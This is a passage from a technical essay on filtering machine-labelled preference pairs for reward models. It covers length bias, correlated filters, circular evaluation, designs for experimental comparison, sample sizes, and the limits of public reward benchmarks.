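A filter this weak can waste a lot of good data. Suppose 95% of the labels on constructed pairs like these are right, and the filter's errors are independent of the labelling errors. An agreement filter that ranks 70% of the pairs correctly would raise the share of right labels to 97.8%, but it would discard 32% of the pairs, and about nine in ten of those would have the right label.

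Language models wrote all the benchmark's answers and tailored prompts, so results on real users' requests may differ. But the test is easier in one respect than filtering for a real project, because each prompt indicates what the user wants. In the one-sentence example, the preference may appear only in the labels, so the filter cannot adapt to it. The developer could add the preference to each prompt before scoring the pair, but Zhou and Li's results suggest this would only partly solve the problem.

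### Length and formatting

Reward models' bias toward long answers is an old problem. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Later reward models can be much worse. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on a version of Skywork 80K and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in several styles. The model ranked 87.6% of pairs correctly when the right answer was longer or more heavily formatted, but only 42.4% when the wrong answer was. They cite earlier work showing that the chosen answer is longer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that training turns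 this mild imbalance into a strong preference for longer answers.

Filtering can then increase the imbalance in the next dataset. Suppose 1,000 pairs are all labeled correctly. The chosen answer is longer or more formatted in 600 of them, and the rejected answer is longer or more formatted in the other 400. The table shows what an agreement filter would keep if it performed as it does on RM-Bench. The last row uses the results Liu and colleagues report for their main 8-billion-parameter model.

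| Filter | Pairs kept | Pairs kept with the longer or more formatted answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | 695 | 76% |
| The same model after reweighting its training data | 668 | 66% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 928 | 63% |

RM-Bench is deliberately difficult, so the effect on ordinary pairs should be smaller. But a new reward model trained on the second row's data would start from data much more imbalanced than the original.

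The reweighting in the third row keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues make small random variations of the trained model and check which ones do better on a given training pair. If those variations also do better on test pairs where style is misleading, giving the training pair more weight should reduce the bias. They weight every training pair this way and retrain the reward model.

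This raised accuracy by 14.2 points when style was misleading and lowered it by 14.0 points when style pointed to the right answer. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench hardly changed, while the RewardBench 2 score fell by 1.4 points. A more detailed version of the method raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. The weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma models, and partly for a Llama model, so a developer may not have to recalculate them for every target.

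The method needs a benchmark that measures the bias, and many of the preferences a project inherits will have no such benchmark. Soft weights based on the filter's own confidence are not a substitute, because a filter biased toward long answers would give low weights to pairs in which a short answer is rightly chosen. Based on the table, borrowing a less biased reward model seems to work better for length and formatting than correcting a badly biased one.

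### Filters with a common ancestor

A second filter helps little if it has the same preferences as the first. This problem is common among open reward models. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had learned from very similar data. If those 16 count as one family, two models picked at random from the top 20 would both belong to it 63% of the time, and three would include at least two from it 91% of the time. Related filters are likely to share errors, so a second one may catch few that the first missed.

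In the one-sentence example, a close relative of the first filter might approve the same 740 pairs. The developer might take this as confirmation, though it adds almost no information. If the second filter instead made its decisions independently, but also agreed with 80% of the ordinary pairs and 20% of the company's, keeping only the pairs that both approve would leave 576 ordinary pairs and 4 of the company's, or 0.7% of the data. Requiring two such filters to agree therefore removes more of the company's preference than using either alone.

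Before combining filters, a developer should find out which base model each one uses, which pairs it was trained on, and who or what labelled them. Different base models are not enough. The two Skywork models from 2024 were built on Llama and Gemma but shared their training pairs, which may be why combining them did not help. Different training data is not always enough either, since many public datasets favour longer answers. A filter that differs in these respects is therefore most useful when the developer has also checked it on the project's own preferences.

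### Correct pairs that look doubtful

Filters also remove correctly labelled pairs because the pairs are difficult. Pace and colleagues cite a finding from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that filtering human labels by confidence made a reward model worse. Losing difficult pairs may help explain this result. The other likely cause is the smaller dataset.

In the 2020 results, doubling the number of human comparisons added only about 1.1 points of accuracy, so discarding half of the pairs at random should lower accuracy by about the same amount, and discarding a quarter by about half a point. A filter that removed many wrong labels could make up for a loss of that size. Any further loss would have to come from which pairs the filter removed.

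Close pairs are useful because human labels on them reflect how divided people are. If 60% of people preferred one kind of answer to another, about 60% of the human labels across many such pairs would favour it, and the reward model would learn a score gap of about 0.4. A base model labelling the same pairs might favour the same kind of answer every time, and if that choice is wrong, more of its labels will not correct it.

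Small improvements are hard to recognise, and length bias can make a reward model even more likely to miss them when the better summary is shorter. On the edited summaries, the larger reward model preferred the improved version in 82.8% of cases, so as an agreement filter it would have discarded about 17% of these pairs. Among pairs where the improvement made the summary shorter, it would have discarded about 37%.

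One precaution is to filter only the machine-made labels, not the human ones. A developer can also send doubtful machine-labeled pairs to people or better judges instead of deleting them, as Liu and colleagues did with the pairs their best reward model disagreed with. This costs more, and the judges may make the same mistakes as the filter.

Another option is to keep a fixed share of the pairs from each topic or level of difficulty. Yi and colleagues similarly kept the best 10% of each digit, because easy-to-draw digits would otherwise have dominated the training data. But their checker still favoured the easier shapes within each digit, which they give as one reason for the plateau. Quotas can keep a topic in the dataset, but the filter still determines which of its pairs remain.

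### Models that learn from one another

Filtered data can also affect other projects. For example, ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in Skywork 80K, and Liu and colleagues used a later version of that dataset as the starting data for Skywork-Reward-V2. Other developers now use the Skywork models. A preference introduced at one point in such a chain can return to an earlier project through a borrowed filter.

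*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two generative models that train on each other's outputs. Earlier work had shown that when a model trains on its own outputs, having people select the ones they prefer gradually brings the model closer to those preferences. With two models, more selection can move a model further from them.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a text model and an image model. Human selection moves the text model one unit in the direction its users want, but this change also moves the image model 1.5 units in the other direction. The text model follows the image model and ends up half a unit worse than without the selection. The example shows that a reversal is mathematically possible, but it is not a realistic forecast. With these numbers, some changes would grow by a factor of about 1.6 each time they passed through both models,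 so repeated training would not settle at this result.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two image generators is more convincing. One model's users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool ones. Each model initially trained on equal amounts of real and human-selected images. The warm model then received 2,000 more selected images per round. This helped when no more than 30% of its generated training images came from the cool model. It lowered the warm model's score in a setting where that share was higher and the extra data therefore included more of the cool model's images.

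Reward models may behave differently, because they score answers rather than produce them, and two projects' preferences will rarely be exact opposites. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that adding more filtered pairs is always safe. A developer who adds a public dataset should find out what its creators selected for.

Keeping some real data in every round also helps. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the share of real data is large enough, the two models settle into a stable state. The distance between that state and the result of training on real data alone is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. For reward models, the closest equivalent to real data is a set of unfiltered, human-labelled pairs. Keeping real data limits the damage but does not rule it out, since the image models began with 50% real data and the extra selected images still made one of them worse.

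## How to test whether the filter helped

After training a reward model on filtered pairs, a developer has to test whether the filter improved it. This test can also be circular, because the easiest way to score the new model is to check how often it agrees with an existing model that ranks answers well, and the best such model available may be the one used as the filter.

### When the filter does the grading

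Suppose a filter ranks 75% of pairs correctly. One reward model trained on its selections copies it exactly. Another ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and its errors are independent of the filter's. The second model scores 80% when tested on correct human labels, and the copy scores 75%. If the test labels come from the filter instead, the copy scores 100% and the second model only 65%, because it matches the filter on the 60% of pairs that both rank correctly and the 5% that both rank incorrectly.

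An equally inaccurate grader that is unrelated to either model does much less harm. It would score the copy at 62.5% and the better model at 65%, which halves the gap but still ranks the better model higher.

The test data can also reintroduce the circularity. If the developer cleans the test set with the same filter, this removes every pair that the filter ranks wrongly, so a copy of the filter scores 100% even against human labels. Public benchmarks can have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues built the pairs in RMB, a benchmark covering 49 kinds of task, from GPT-4's ratings with some checking by people, so it may favour reward models trained on GPT-4's choices. Human labels can also be too closely tied to the filter. If the annotators who filter the training pairs also label the test pairs, a reward model scores higher by learning their personal tastes.

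### Two attempts to separate the roles

Pace and colleagues argued against grading answers with the reward model that had selected them. For West-of-N, they trained a separate evaluator, the Autorater, on the human test set, which none of their reward models had trained on. Its judgments matched 71.3% of the human labels on summaries outside its training data. They also used GPT-4 as a grader and gave it each pair of answers in both orders. One rival method needed a language model to label its pairs, and they used PaLM 2 so that GPT-4 would not be grading a model trained on GPT-4's labels.

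The Autorater was largely, but not completely, separate from the reward models. The Autorater and the reward models for summaries all used T5 language models, so they may share some preferences from pretraining. The Autorater also learned from the same test labels that produced the accuracy figures, so its ratings and those figures are not fully independent. GPT-4 has neither connection, and in direct comparisons it also preferred summaries from the language model trained with West-of-N.

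In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) used two controls to test for circularity. Their method trains a language model directly on preference pairs and gives less weight to pairs whose reasoning looks unreliable. A verifier that checks arithmetic, facts and contradictions helps select the pairs, and a verifier of the same family helps set the weights, so the same mistake could affect both steps. In one control, they removed the verifier from pair selection and relied on a judge alone. In the other, they kept the verifier in pair selection but set the weights with an independent verifier based on a different model and data.

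The first control made the pairs noisier, but the method still outperformed ordinary direct preference optimisation. The second slightly shifted the calibration, which was corrected by rescaling, and the trends matched the main results. The paper describes these results only in words, so readers can't tell how much of the advantage remained. Both controls also used the same judge, which ranked the candidate answers for four of the six tasks.

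The human evaluation is more informative, although it used only 200 examples per task. On summaries, the advantage was 3.6 points whether the judge or people did the rating. On open-ended factual questions, it was 3.3 points in the main evaluation but 0.7 with human raters, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. A developer can test a reward model in a similar way by repeating the filtering with an unrelated filter and checking whether the gain remains.

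### Five training sets

A sound test trains the same reward model on five versions of the same data. Suppose there are 10,000 synthetic pairs, and the borrowed filter keeps 6,000. The five training sets are:

1. **No filter:** all 10,000 pairs.
2. **Random deletion:** 6,000 pairs chosen at random.
3. **The target's own filter:** the 6,000 pairs whose labels an earlier version of the target considers most probable.
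4. **The borrowed filter:** the 6,000 pairs it keeps.
5. **Human filtering:** 6,000 pairs whose labels people have approved.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Random deletion and no filter | The cost of having fewer pairs |
| Own filter and random deletion | The value of the target's own judgment |
| Borrowed filter and own filter | The value of using an outside model |
| Human filtering and borrowed filter | The room left for better filtering |
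| Borrowed filter and no filter | The net effect of filtering |

If the scores are 70% with no filter, 69% after random deletion and 71% with the borrowed filter, the filter beats random deletion by two points but improves on no filter by only one. The one-point gain determines whether to use the filter on this dataset. The two-point difference is more useful for deciding whether to collect more pairs and filter those too.

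All five runs should start from the same language model and use the same settings. Training length is harder to match. One pass through the data gives the unfiltered set more training steps, while equal steps give the smaller sets more passes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a second pass sometimes improved its reward models, so a difference in training length could be mistaken for an effect of filtering. Comparisons among the four sets of equal size do not have this problem.

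A filter may also help just by changing the mix of topics, as may have happened with Skywork 80K. A second random set with the same mix of topics as the filtered data would test for this. If having people check all 10,000 pairs is too expensive, the developer can run the whole comparison on a smaller pool.

The final scores should come from new human labels in the target domain. The test prompts should resemble what users will send and should not appear in the training data. The answers should come from the current language model. The annotators should not see the filter's outputs, and nobody should remove a test pair because its human label conflicts with the filter's output.

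None of the studies discussed so far ran all five versions. Liu and colleagues came closest in the first round of Skywork-Reward-V2, which included unfiltered, judge-filtered and human-filtered pairs. But their filtered sets were smaller than the unfiltered one, and they didn't randomly delete pairs to make a set of matching size. Lin and colleagues tested random deletion but not a borrowed filter, and Yeh and Li trained language models instead of reward models.

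### How many labels are enough

Suppose a reward model ranks about 70% of 500 human-labelled pairs correctly. The standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 points

A gain of 1.9 points, the size of ALMoST's gain from its borrowed filter, is about ten pairs out of 500. If the two reward models were tested on separate samples of 500 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points, so the gain could easily be noise.

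Testing both models on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose there are 20 such pairs, and the new model is right on 15 of them. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. If there are 50 such pairs and the new model is right on 30, the gain is still ten pairs, but the chance rises to about 20%. A paired test accounts for the number of these pairs, which can't be worked out from the two accuracies alone.

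Suppose a developer tests both models on the same pairs and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.9 points at the 5% significance level. If exactly one of the models is right on 10% of the pairs, the developer would need about 2,200 pairs. If that share is 20%, the developer would need about 4,300. With a separate sample for each model, the developer would need about 9,000 pairs per model. Wrong test labels make the gain harder to detect. If 85% of the labels are right and the errors are random, a gain of 1.9 points will appear as about 1.3.

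A paired test accounts only for chance in which pairs were sampled. Training results also vary from run to run, so each of the five versions should be trained several times.

### Why one public benchmark is not enough

Public benchmarks save the cost of new labels, but a model that scores high on one may not score high on others. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed about the same. The table shows four of these models.

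| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of six newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX 8B | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B, second 2024 version | 94.3 | 67.4 |
| QRM-Gemma 27B | 94.4 | 60.1 |

The last two models score almost the same on RewardBench but differ by more than seven points on the newer tests. The smallest model has the highest average on those tests, despite scoring nine points lower than the last two on RewardBench. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

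By late 2026, researchers commonly used several tests together. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, reports results on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench (factual and logical correctness), and both parts of PPE (human preferences and correctness). Some of these tests have little room left for improvement. The experimental Skywork model trained with flipped pairs scored 97.8 on RewardBench and 96.0 on RM-Bench, but 86.5 on RewardBench 2 and 79.8 on the human preferences part of PPE. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists 188 models and describes the benchmark as not saturated.

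RewardBench 2 is harder partly because a model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of its prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in public datasets. But it still relies partly on machine judgments, because two language models had to agree on which answers in its factuality section were accurate. *UXBench Pro* (2026) points out that such benchmarks do not measure whether a reward model captures the preferences of different users.

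Models can rank differently on fresh human labels than on benchmarks. In Liu and colleagues' main results, GPT-4o averaged 70.4 on the seven benchmarks and the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model averaged 75.2. On a separate set of human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people 74.3% of the time and the Skywork model 71.0%. Liu and colleagues do not give the size of this set, so the reversal could be noise.

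Overlap between training and test data can also inflate scores. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 consecutive words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both prompts and answers for runs as short as five, used a language model to dismiss common phrases, and found no further overlap. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed 27 of 12,999 prompts because they either matched a test prompt exactly or shared both wording and a specific detail, such as a title or name, with one.

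Such checks can miss paraphrases and datasets derived from a benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model, which leaves little time for them to enter that model's training data. A developer should also check what the borrowed filter was trained on, since a filter that has seen the test pairs may favour training pairs that resemble them.

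### Ranking pairs, choosing answers and training

Accuracy on stored pairs measures how well a reward model ranks existing answers. A filter does the same task, so accuracy is the right measure for choosing one, as long as the stored pairs resemble those it will screen. Best-of-N sampling instead requires the reward model to find the best of many new answers, and reinforcement learning requires it to keep giving useful scores while the language model changes in response to them.

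Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict performance in these other uses. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven tests. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also found that three training methods ranked in the same order by pair accuracy and by how often their reward models picked the best of four answers.

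A reward model's benchmark accuracy can be only weakly related to its best-of-N results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its rank correlation with best-of-N results was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two older benchmarks. These values are weak evidence because the comparison covered only six reward models. Repeated West-of-N also showed that a reward model can get better at choosing among new answers while its accuracy gains on stored pairs shrink.

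Benchmark scores predict the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse language models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model or was trained on different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

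They therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. This is a good reason to train a new reward model even when a stronger one is available as a filter.

Liu and colleagues' results also show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will improve the model trained with it. Two of their reward models scored 93.1 and 93.4 on RewardBench, and they used each to train the same Llama model. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama model averaged 33.2 over four tests. Training with the first reward model lowered that average to 31.6, while training with the second raised it to 38.2.

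If the reward model will choose among finished answers, the developer should test it with best-of-N sampling from the current language model and have people compare the chosen answers. If it will be used for reinforcement learning, the best evidence comes from a short training run for each of the most important training sets, with people grading the resulting answers. A rising reward is not evidence of success, because it comes from the reward model under test.
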